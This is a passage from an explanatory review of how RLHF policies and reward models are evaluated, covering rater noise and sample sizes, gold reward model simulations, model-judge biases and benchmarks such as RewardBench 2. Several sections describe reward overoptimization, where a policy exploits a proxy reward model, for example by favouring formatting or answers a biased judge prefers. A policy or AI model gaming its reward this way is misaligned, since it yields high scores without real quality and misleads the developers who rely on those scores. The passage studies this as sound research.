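At $1.30 to $1.55 each, 4,730 comparisons would cost about $6,100 to $7,300. The 65% row may be more realistic for two similar policies, and the comparisons it lists would cost up to about $11,300.

Many studies are much smaller. The human evaluation by Shen and co-authors used 500 questions. With that many comparisons and perfect raters, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of about 56%. With 73% agreement, the true win rate would have to be about 59% for the same chance of detection.

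Ties increase the number of comparisons needed. When Meta compared its largest Llama 2 chat model with ChatGPT, Llama 2 won 36% of the time and tied 31.5% of the time, so it won about 52.6% of the comparisons that had a winner. Reliably detecting that lead would take about 3,000 comparisons with a winner, even with perfect raters, but 4,000 prompts with this share of ties provide only about 2,700. Meta therefore reasonably described the two models as "on par".

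Paying three people to judge each comparison and taking the majority vote costs more here than using one rater per comparison. At 73% agreement, the majority would be wrong only 7% of the time, and about 2,900 comparisons would be enough. But that would take 8,800 judgments, compared with 4,700 with one rater per comparison. Repeated ratings make more sense when prompts are scarce or when researchers want to measure agreement.

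We can partly check the assumption of independent, symmetric errors against data from Stiennon and colleagues. Given the agreement rates in that data, the assumption predicts that the majority vote of three labelers will match a researcher's choice about 79% of the time. The actual figure was 77%, up from 72% for a single labeler, so the assumption is a decent approximation for summaries.

The formula also fails when raters are more reliable on some comparisons than on others. Suppose raters are always right on half of the comparisons and guess on the rest. Two raters then agree 75% of the time on average, so the formula gives a sample twice as large. But the guessing cuts the gap from 3 points to 1.5, so the researchers need four times as many comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, emphasizes that annotators also differ in reliability, but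 that alone doesn't break the formula if the researchers assign raters at random.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones because a bigger sample doesn't reduce them. If people would prefer the new policy's answers only 48% of the time after checking the facts, but its confident tone adds 5 points, the observed win rate is 53%. Collecting thousands of comparisons would make the researchers more certain that the new policy is better, which is wrong.

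### What if disagreement isn't error?

The calculation assumes that one answer in every pair is truly better, so when two raters disagree, at least one has made a mistake. But one person may want a short answer and another a thorough one, and people may sincerely disagree about whether an answer is offensive. Ouyang and colleagues note that their own contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They write that a single model is unlikely to suit everyone when people disagree, and that the average preference may be the wrong target. For a text that mainly affects a minority group, for example, they suggest giving more weight to labelers from that group.

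If all disagreement reflects differences in values, dividing by 2A − 1 is a mistake, because the judgments contain no errors to correct for. The 53% is then the share of judgments in the population that favour the new policy. The original 2,180 comparisons are enough, even with 73% agreement, as long as a different, randomly chosen person makes each one.

That condition is a demanding one. People with stable tastes tend to favour the same policy again and again, so 50 judgments from one person contain less information about the population than 50 judgments from 50 people. The usual adjustment is:

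effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. If 40 raters share the 2,180 comparisons and ρ is only 0.02, the comparisons are worth about 1,050 independent ones. No matter how many more comparisons those raters made, the effective number would never exceed 40 / 0.02 = 2,000, so the researchers would need to recruit more people. Chatbot Arena is less affected by this problem because it has fewer than three votes per user, although its users choose to take part and may not resemble the wider public.

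An average win rate can hide disagreement between groups of people. If 80% of people prefer the new policy 60% of the time and the other 20% prefer it only 25% of the time, the overall win rate is 53%. Reporting this as a small improvement for everyone would be misleading. Detecting a 3-point difference within each group takes about 2,180 comparisons per group.

The right calculation depends on whose preferences the evaluation is supposed to measure. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classes InstructGPT under an "extension" model, in which annotators extend the judgment of the designers. Under this model, an annotator whose values differ from the researchers' counts as inaccurate, and collecting more labels doesn't fix the problem if the annotators' values lean consistently one way. OpenAI tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. If annotators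 are supposed to represent the public, selecting them for agreement with researchers removes some of the differences that the evaluation should measure.

Annotators seem to disagree because of both error and differing values, in proportions that vary by task. When the researchers on the summarization project discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose from at most about 80% to about 95%. Much of their disagreement was therefore probably due to oversight or a loose definition of a good summary, though some researchers may have given in to a colleague. These researchers shared a goal, but raters of controversial answers may not.

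A third possibility is that some raters have no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a response on the spot because someone asked for one. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency was biased in one direction, whereas we would expect random noise alone to change fewer verdicts and in no consistent direction.

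Showing raters some of the same comparisons twice, with a gap in between, would help separate these cases. A rater with a stable preference should give the same answer both times, even if other people disagree. Suppose raters agree with each other 73% of the time but with their own earlier answers 90% of the time. If the evaluation is meant to measure the public's preferences, and each comparison goes to a new person, the correction should use the 90%. The researchers would then need 2,180 / 0.8, or about 2,700 comparisons, instead of 4,700. This method would underestimate the noise if raters remembered their first answers or made the same mistake twice.

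## Can model judges or simulated preferences replace the human annotators?

Researchers can train and evaluate a policy without human raters by replacing them with a large reward model or a language model, or by choosing tasks whose answers a program can check. These methods cost far less than human ratings, but they don't measure quite the same thing.

### Gold reward models

For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI needed far more measurements than they could afford to buy from people. They simulated the people instead:

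1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as true quality. This is the gold reward model.
2. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the researchers labelled the answer with the higher gold score as better. They made 100,000 preference pairs and held out 10% of them.
3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the rest, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
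4. They optimized a policy against a proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO.
5. They scored the resulting answers with the gold reward model and plotted this score against the policy's distance from its starting point.

The proxy does the job of an ordinary reward model in RLHF. The gold score typically rose at first and then fell, and two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-N: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

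reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here R is the gold score, set to zero for the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Roughly, α is how quickly quality improves at first, and β is how quickly further optimization reduces the gain.

For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α / 2β. The researchers published their constants only as plots, so suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2. The peak is then at d = 2.5, where R = 1.25. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1) / N, which lets us convert the distance into a number of answers:

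| Answers sampled (N) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these values, picking the best of ten answers achieves 72% of the maximum gain, and going from 1,400 answers to 60,000 loses only 7% of that maximum. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) by the same calculation. The two distances aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement.

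The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. They found that β fell as the proxy grew, so larger proxies could withstand more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were barely better than chance, whatever their size.

### What does the simulation assume about people?

The gold reward model gives each answer one fixed score, and the answer with the higher score is always preferred, however small the gap. People are less consistent, and when they disagree because they want different things, no single score can represent all their preferences.

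In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment with open models to test whether several reward models together resist overoptimization better than one. They ran it with the gold labels unchanged and again with 25% of them flipped. Without this noise, averaging the scores of five reward models prevented overoptimization under best-of-N. With the noise, averaging no longer prevented it, but more cautious rules, such as using the lowest of the five scores, still did. A team that tested only without noise might therefore have chosen averaging.

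The 25% noise level that Coste and colleagues used is probably too high. They chose it because annotators often disagree on about 25% of comparisons, but two raters who each err 25% of the time would disagree on 37.5%. If all disagreement is random error, 25% disagreement means each rater errs about 15% of the time. Random flips also can't reproduce systematic mistakes, like the crowdworkers' trust in assertive answers.

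Another assumption is that the gold and proxy reward models make different mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the GPT-3 architecture for all its reward models, and lists correlation between them as a reason its results might not transfer to real RLHF. If the gold reward model shares a proxy's weakness, a policy that exploits that weakness will raise the gold score too.

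One of their examples shows that the gold scores can be wrong. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado. The proxy scored it much higher than the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34, which is the kind of overoptimization the simulation is meant to show. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole that damages vehicles, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

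A gold reward model is therefore useful for studying how overoptimization depends on factors such as the amount of training data. It is much less useful for deciding which of two real reward models is better, because it would have to be more trustworthy than both. If it were, developers should train with it instead, unless it is too slow.

### How well do model judges agree with people?

A model judge is a language model that researchers ask to rate or compare answers. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulator in which such judges replace crowdworkers. It uses 13 simulated annotators, made by combining several OpenAI models with different prompts. Human comparisons cost $300 per 1,000 and simulated ones cost $12, so the price of testing one policy on 805 instructions fell from $242 to about $10.

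The simulated annotators matched the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, and another person matched it 66% of the time. These figures are low partly because the majority is often wrong. Under the random-error model used earlier to calculate sample sizes, 66% agreement implies that each person errs about 26% of the time and the majority about 17%, so even a perfect judge would match the majority only 83% of the time.

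Dubois and colleagues also ranked eleven systems in the simulator and with people, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.98. This is weak evidence that the simulator can rank similar systems, because these eleven differed widely. Their win rates with human raters, against a common reference model, ranged from 6.5% to 69.8%. The simulator reversed the order of two systems that people rated similarly. With human raters, a policy trained with PPO won 55.1% of the time and ChatGPT 52.9%. In the simulator, ChatGPT won 61.4% and the PPO policy 46.8%, though each pipeline trained its own PPO policy. Two policies trained with slightly different reward models are likely to be at least as close in human ratings, so the simulator could misorder them too.

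In a further, more worrying test, PPO raised the policy's win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% in the simulator. But when people rated a PPO policy trained on simulated preferences, its win rate was 43%, compared with 44% for the starting model. Assuming both results refer to the same checkpoint, human ratings showed none of the simulator's 10-point gain.

High agreement with people on individual comparisons doesn't guarantee the right overall result. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as the full pool of simulated annotators did. But when Dubois and colleagues used it for both training labels and evaluation, overoptimization disappeared, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. Neither result matched the human data. They attribute the mismatch to GPT-4's verdicts varying too little. Human inconsistency, they argue, makes the reward model worse and therefore easier to exploit.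 When they added random noise to the simulated training labels, overoptimization returned.

If the aim is to measure what people in general prefer, using a single judge is like having one rater make every comparison. At the correlation of 0.02 assumed in the earlier example of repeated raters, any number of its verdicts would give no more information than 1 / 0.02 = 50 independent ones.

Later evidence on agreement is similar. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, and a group of AI annotators did so about 64% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 400 comparisons with human labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement, 71.0%, and cost about $0.001 per comparison. This test counted ties as a third option, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those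 from *AlpacaFarm*.

### Bias towards length, position and formatting

Soumik also gave the judges pairs of answers that differed in only one respect, so that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for one version minus the share for the other. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias.

| Judge | Bias towards formatted text | Bias towards longer answers |
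|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The longer answers were padded to almost three times the original length. With only 50 such pairs, a judge that never called a tie would need a score about 0.28 away from zero to rule out chance. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama showed clear evidence of a length bias. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. People in the *AlpacaFarm* study preferred longer answers too, so replacing them with a judge doesn't necessarily add a length bias.

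Formatting had the largest effect. Two people who looked at 30 of the formatting pairs preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, so people don't share most of the judges' preference for formatting.

Evidence is mixed on position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because it comes first or second. Soumik found position-bias scores of at most 0.04, but the answers in each pair were identical, so a tie was the obvious verdict. Answers that differ but are almost equally good would be a harder test. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) swapped the order of the answers for judges that handle both images and text, and some of those judges were sensitive to the change. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Combining this with a scoring rubric and step-by-step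 reasoning raised agreement with people by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.

### When the judge is related to the policy

Judges also tend to favor answers from their own model. This bias is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Using a more capable judge may not help. Soumik cites 2026 research that found no strong correlation between a judge's capability and this bias.

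The bias can also reach a policy through its training data. Using the same language model to label the preference pairs for a reward model and to judge the resulting policy sets up the correlated failure that Casper and colleagues described for human raters. If the model favors formatted text, the policy will learn to produce it and will score higher whether or not its answers are any better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias score of 0.76, a policy that had learned nothing except formatting would have an 88% win rate against an unformatted baseline, counting ties as half a win.

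Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured the effect of such a relationship. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these "students" against each other. The paper's leakage score measures how much judges favor their own students. If each of two judges gave its own student a 60% win rate and the other's student 40%, the score would be 20%.

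For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score was 23.6% when the teachers were also the judges, 8.9% when the judge was another model from the same series (such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o), and 2.8% when it was an older related model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. For GPT-4o and Llama, the effect was close to zero.

Most of these experiments used supervised training on a teacher's answers, which isn't RLHF. In the experiment closest to RLHF, the teachers labeled preference pairs for DPO, and the score was only 5.2%. That is still enough to matter when two reward models differ by a few points. The judges could hardly identify their own students' answers, so asking them to ignore the relationship is unlikely to work. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%.

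Even when a judge didn't label any data, it may share blind spots with models built from the same base. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold judge on pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes, used its labels to train smaller generative reward models, and then used the same judge to rate the policies trained with those reward models. All the models belonged to the Qwen3 family, so the judge was connected to the reward models through both its labels and shared ancestry.

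The gold judge gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. In seven of eight matched comparisons, it rated policies higher when their reward model also skipped the reasoning. Those policies may really be better, or the judge may share a preference with their reward models. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility, and had a different Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories. It chose the story from the no-reasoning side 42 times, or 52.5%, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the result doesn't settle the question.

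One of the highly rated policies began 94% of its stories with the same line. Neither a model judge nor a human rater can see this when comparing two stories at a time.

A judge from an unrelated model family avoids the most direct circularity, but it may still share biases with the policy's reward model. Researchers can check for this by having people rate a sample of the comparisons, which costs much less than having them rate every one.

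### Tasks with checkable answers

A program can compare the answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use such checks as the reward in training, which lets them score huge numbers of answers without anyone reading them.

The same checks can evaluate a reward model. Researchers train a policy with the reward model, or use it to pick the best of several sampled answers (best-of-N), and count how many of the resulting answers are correct. A wrong answer fails the check even if it sounds confident or is neatly formatted. Wen, Zhong and colleagues caught their raters' mistakes with checks like these. People still have to write the problems and tests, but only once.

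Many important tasks have no such check. Yang and colleagues list creative writing, open-ended questions and complex interactions by AI agents, where several outcomes may be valid and their quality depends on context or long-term consequences. Even for a math problem, checking the final answer doesn't show whether the explanation is clear or the reasoning sound, so a policy that replied with only the correct number would get full marks.

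These tasks also have a drawback for choosing a reward model. If a program can check the answers, developers can use the program as the reward and may not need a learned reward model. They need one mainly for tasks that can't be checked automatically, so a good result in math is useful evidence about chatbot answers only if the reward model's strengths carry over. They may not, since the judges' bias in the leakage experiments was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as math, and larger on subjective ones. A judge or reward model that looks unbiased in math may still be biased when it assesses writing.

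### How do RLHF papers evaluate their policies now?

Some recent studies use no human raters. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds of RLHF with the 7-billion-parameter reward model from *AlpacaFarm* in place of human labelers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also uses a simulated set-up, because human analysis was too expensive. It acknowledges that people's preferences vary more than a model's and calls for further tests in real settings. The October 2026 study by Raychev and colleagues relies on the gold judge and the small check with a second model.

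These three papers are not a representative sample, since they all study how policies respond to imperfect rewards, a topic that suits simulation. A company about to release a chatbot has more reason to pay for human ratings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still says the final system needs testing against held-out human judgments and adversarial prompts, along with safety tests.

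Shen and co-authors claim that researchers rely on the results of RLHF, and that judging those results often takes human annotation. The first claim fits all three papers, which train policies and compare them, but the second doesn't, and it was already too strong as a general description in 2023, when the gold set-up was a year old.

Human judgment still enters these evaluations at an earlier stage. The *AlpacaFarm* reward model learned from human preferences, and the gold judge for stories learned from Reddit votes. Researchers also justify model judges by their agreement with human labels, which *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats as a noisy target rather than the truth. Collecting labels once and reusing them saves a lot of money, but any bias in them affects every study that uses the same gold reward model. Researchers who can't afford new human ratings can't directly measure that effect.

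## Is accuracy on held-out preference pairs a good enough measure?

The most common way to test a reward model without training a policy is to compare its scores with labels that already exist. Ranking accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score:

accuracy = (number of pairs with r(x, chosen) > r(x, rejected)) / (number of pairs)

A reward model gets that pair right whether it gives the scattering answer 2.0 and the sea answer 0.5, or gives them 0.6 and 0.5. Random scores get 50% of pairs right on average.

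Accuracy became the default because it is easy to measure. Developers who train on preference pairs already have labels and can set some aside, and they don't have to know the ground-truth reward or train a policy. Doubling all the scores, or adding a constant to every score for one prompt, leaves accuracy unchanged, so researchers can compare reward models that use different scales, and even generative reward models that only pick the better response. The test is also quick. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes for an average reward model with 8 billion parameters.

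### From validation splits to public test sets

The simplest test set is a validation split, a part of the preference data that developers keep out of training. It was labeled by the same annotators as the training data and has the same kinds of prompts and answers. If the annotators liked long answers too much, a reward model that learned their bias will score well on it. Groups that hold out different data also can't compare their accuracy scores.

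*RewardBench*, released in 2024, provided a common test for reward models. Its 2,985 prompts cover chat, safety and reasoning, and many pairs have a verifiable reason for the label, such as a bug in one of two programs. But a reward model that simply scored longer answers higher would do well on its easiest chat pairs, where the better answers average 2,283 characters and the worse ones 646. Many prompts also came from existing chatbot tests, which developers may have used while building their models. By October 2024, the leading score was 94.1%. The maintainers have since frozen the leaderboard, and warn that many of the top models were unintentionally trained on contaminated data.

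RM-Bench uses the same pool of prompts but varies the style and length of the answers, to catch reward models that judge by appearance. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists SteerLM-RM-70B with 88.8% on RewardBench but 52.5% on RM-Bench, which is barely better than guessing.

RMB took its prompts from real conversations with chatbots and added comparisons among more than two answers, but its labels for which answers are better come from a model judge. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues present Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which avoids a model judge for part of its data by combining votes from Chatbot Arena with 2,555 prompts that have checkable answers.

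### How Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2

About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 (2025) are unpublished questions from real users. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with twenty common chatbot tests to rule out overlap, and cut an initial set of around 3,000 to 1,865. Outside the Ties domain, every prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | What settled the labels |
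|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain false statements | Two model judges that had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program, then people |
| Math | 183 | The result is wrong | A majority vote among models' answers, then people |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request they should refuse | A model judge with a rubric, then people |
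| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | The way the answers were generated |
| Ties | 102 | They are not among the several correct answers | People |

The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

Having four answers leaves more room between a random guess (25%) and a good score, but it also makes the test harder. A reward model that ranks the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time will get between 70% and 90% of sets of four right, depending on how often its mistakes fall on the same prompt. Malik and colleagues found scores about 20 points lower than on RewardBench, and part of that drop may come from the format rather than from harder questions.

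### How the Ties score works

Some questions have many correct answers. Malik and colleagues use the example "Name a color of the rainbow". The scores below, for two reward models called "Even" and "Picky", are invented.

| Answer | Even | Picky |
|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Green (correct) | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Violet (correct) | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Ties score combines two checks. The first is whether every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and both reward models pass it. The second is whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. Even passes this check because its lowest-scoring correct answer is 1.2 above brown, and its correct answers differ by at most 0.8. Picky's gaps are 0.5 and 3.5, so it fails.

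A policy trained with Picky would gain seven times as much reward by switching from violet to red as by switching from brown to violet. It would mostly learn to say "red". Ordinary accuracy can't detect this, because Picky never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one.

### What are the leading scores?

The best average that Malik and colleagues report is 84.1%. This table shows the two highest-scoring systems in their comparison, along with two well-known model judges:

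| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | LMUnit (Qwen2.5, 72B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Math | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

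With this number of prompts, the margin of error on the top average is about two points, so Skywork's lead over LMUnit could be luck. For precise instruction following alone, the margin is about seven points. Different models also lead in different domains, so a developer who cares mainly about math would do better with Gemini than with Skywork or LMUnit.

Higher scores have appeared since. Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a web page that collects published results, lists a score of 92.1 on RewardBench 2 without naming the model. It also lists a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 at 97.8 on RewardBench, 96 on RM-Bench and 89.3 on RMB. These figures need checking against the original papers, but they suggest that scores on the older test sets can't rise much further.

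High scores on the first version of RewardBench may also reflect tuning to that test. Malik and colleagues raise this possibility because scores on the old and new versions correlated less for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves.

### What does accuracy leave out?

Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. Suppose the reward models "Careful" and "Reckless" each get three pairs out of four right. Careful puts the better answer 2 points ahead in those three pairs and 0.1 behind in the fourth. Reckless puts it 0.1 ahead in three and 5 behind in the fourth. Both have 75% accuracy, but the average training loss is 0.28 for Careful and 1.73 for Reckless. If a policy can produce answers like the bad one in the fourth pair, Reckless will push it strongly towards them. (Some variants of accuracy weight each error by the harm it could do.)

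Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration. A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities implied by its scores match how often people make that choice. For example, when it implies an 80% chance that people prefer one answer, they should prefer it in 80% of such cases. Doubling every reward makes the predictions more extreme without changing the accuracy, but developers can offset that by doubling the KL penalty too. It is harder to fix a model that is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about cooking.

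No test set contains every kind of answer that a policy might write. Malik and colleagues had trouble finding bad answers for the Safety domain because most recent models refused correctly. They had to use older or deliberately unsafe models, and prompts that made other models misbehave. Some of the factual errors are also artificial, because the researchers told models to insert subtle mistakes. Reward models caught these more easily than the mistakes that models make on their own, so accuracy on artificial errors may overstate how well a reward model will catch natural ones.

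The ranking of reward models can reverse on a new subject. In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions in Chinese. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2 but 70.9% on the legal pairs, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version scored 78.4% and 78.1%. The language may explain the reversal as much as the subject does, but a developer choosing between the two by their RewardBench 2 scores would have picked the worse one for this task.

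Average accuracy also hides the difference between easy and hard pairs. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, InternLM2-7B-Reward gets 99.2% on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs and 69.5% on its hard ones. Adding more easy pairs would raise its overall score even if the reward model stayed the same. Hard pairs probably matter more for training, because one policy's answers to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality.

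### Why noisy labels limit the score

Even a perfect reward model can't reach 100% if some of the labels are wrong. If its true accuracy is a, and each label is wrong with probability e independently of the reward model's mistakes, the measured accuracy is:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If human raters make random errors and agree 73% of the time, about 16% of their ratings are wrong. A perfect reward model would then score 84% against those ratings. One with a true accuracy of 90% would score 77%, and one with 80% would score 70%, so noise also shrinks the differences between reward models' scores.

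The 84% limit holds only if all pairs are equally hard for the raters. Suppose instead that they always agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. Two raters still agree 73% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is 46% + 27% = 73%. Any other mixture of clear and unclear pairs with the same agreement rate gives a limit between 73% and 84%.

The same limit applies if the raters make no mistakes but want different things. A reward model ranks each pair only one way, so at best it can match the majority. If 70% of people prefer answer A and one randomly chosen person labels the pair, ranking A first will match the label 70% of the time.

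This makes a single percentage hard to interpret. The standard reward model of Shen and co-authors had an accuracy of 75.6%. If two raters would agree on 73% of their pairs, that score could be close to the highest achievable accuracy or more than eight points below it. Test sets with human labels should report rater agreement because the limit depends on it.

But a low score doesn't prove that the labels are noisy. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, 14 reasonably good reward models scored 59.5% to 63.5% on PPE's human votes. They scored 57.5% to 64.6% on the part of PPE with checkable answers, where rater disagreement can't be the cause of low scores.

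The usual remedy is to drop disputed pairs, but these are often the hard ones. Huang and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear gap in quality, and only when a person confirmed the automatic verdict. In a blind check on 5% of the pairs (about 67), people agreed with each other 79.2% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. By the calculation above, labels from one such person would limit accuracy to between 79% and 88%. Claude Opus 4.7 got 86.9%, and 91.8% when it could also see a reference answer. Because 91.8% is above that range, the confirmed labels are probably more accurate than one person's, although the model may also make some of the same errors as the automatic scorer.

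### Where do the labels come from?

| Test set | Source of the labels |
|---|---|
| Validation split | Whoever labelled the training data, often one rater per pair |
| RewardBench | Earlier ratings and answers with known errors, with checks by hand |
| RM-Bench | Correctness of the content |
| RMB | A model judge |
| PPE | Votes from Chatbot Arena, and known correct answers |
| RewardBench 2 | Model judges, programs and people, depending on the domain |
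| LegalRewardBench | Rules or a model judge, then a person |

The test set therefore still relies on human annotation, but needs less of it. People checked all 895 examples in four of RewardBench 2's domains. If each check took five minutes, that would be about 75 hours of work. Malik and colleagues could then test more than 100 reward models with no further labelling. This addresses Shen and co-authors' complaint about cost, but not their complaint about reliability.

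Labels from model judges can be unstable. For Factuality, Malik and colleagues first labelled the answers with GPT-4o. They then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate answer in each set of four, and threw out the roughly 30% of prompts on which the two models disagreed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had therefore picked the labelled answer for every remaining prompt, yet it scores only 73.3% on Factuality in the finished benchmark. This is most likely because the researchers changed how they asked for the judgment, in which case another wording could have produced different labels.

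Which response counts as correct can also depend on a choice of values. In one Safety example, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun. The right answer is a refusal and the three wrong answers are instructions, though many people would prefer the instructions with a warning about infection. Malik and colleagues left out several of the most debated categories, but no checker can settle which response is correct in the ones that remain.

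### Gehrmann's case for borrowing from evaluation metrics

Translation and summarization researchers have spent decades developing evaluation metrics, which are programs that score text. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models do much the same job and that their developers are repeating old mistakes. His analysis of papers from 2021 to 2025 found that citations between the two fields made up less than 10% of the total.

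He also tested each kind of model on the other field's task. On hard translation pairs, he compared CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, with GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter Aya Expanse. CometKiwi was the most accurate on English-to-Chinese translations, at 86% compared with 80% and 79% for the other two. It was within a percentage point of the best model on English-to-German translations, but was the least accurate on translations into English from either language. These results support testing older metrics as a baseline, but they don't show that older metrics are generally better.

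His other test used human judgments of whether a source article supports a summary. A dedicated metric had a correlation of 0.59 with these judgments, compared with 0.50 for the best general-purpose language model, but the dedicated metric had the advantage of training on the same kind of data. The language models' accuracy was about 70% to 74%, and the human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so label noise may hide much of the difference between these models.

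Gehrmann recommends that benchmarks for reward models measure calibration, and he criticizes RewardBench 2 for leaving it out. The benchmark's Ties score does take into account the size of the gaps between rewards, but it doesn't strictly measure calibration, because doubling every reward would change the implied probabilities and leave the score the same.

Research on metrics also distinguishes segment-level tests, which check whether a metric ranks individual outputs correctly, from system-level tests, which check whether it ranks whole systems correctly. Gehrmann says that RewardBench 2 is closer to a system-level test and calls for more segment-level ones. This is puzzling, because accuracy compares individual answers, which fits his own description of segment-level testing. Reward-model research arguably lacks system-level tests. To run one, researchers could collect answers to the same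 prompts from 20 existing policies, average the reward model's scores for each policy, and compare the resulting order with the order from human ratings. Prompt-dependent shifts wouldn't affect the order, because they would add the same amount to every policy's average.

He also makes a more basic objection in his paper, to general benchmarks themselves. Companies want their chatbots to behave differently, for example on when to refuse, so a reward model that suits one company may score badly on a public test. He doesn't want the two fields to merge either, since a measure that everyone optimizes stops being a good measure.

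### Accuracy in papers from late 2026

Papers still usually report accuracy as their main result. Huang and colleagues use it as their primary metric. *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, which appears to be the conference version of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, claims the best results on seven benchmarks for reward models.

Chen and colleagues' headline result is an average accuracy of 81.1% across RewardBench and RM-Bench. Their generative reward model lists the differences between two answers, decides which matter, and then picks a winner. They also trained policies with DPO, so they didn't rely on accuracy alone. But the average combines different results on the two benchmarks. An older reward model, ArmoRM, scores higher than theirs on RewardBench (90.4% to 86.1%) and lower on RM-Bench (67.7% to 76.1%). Which model is better for a developer depends on whether their policy is more likely to produce answers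 like those in RewardBench or RM-Bench.

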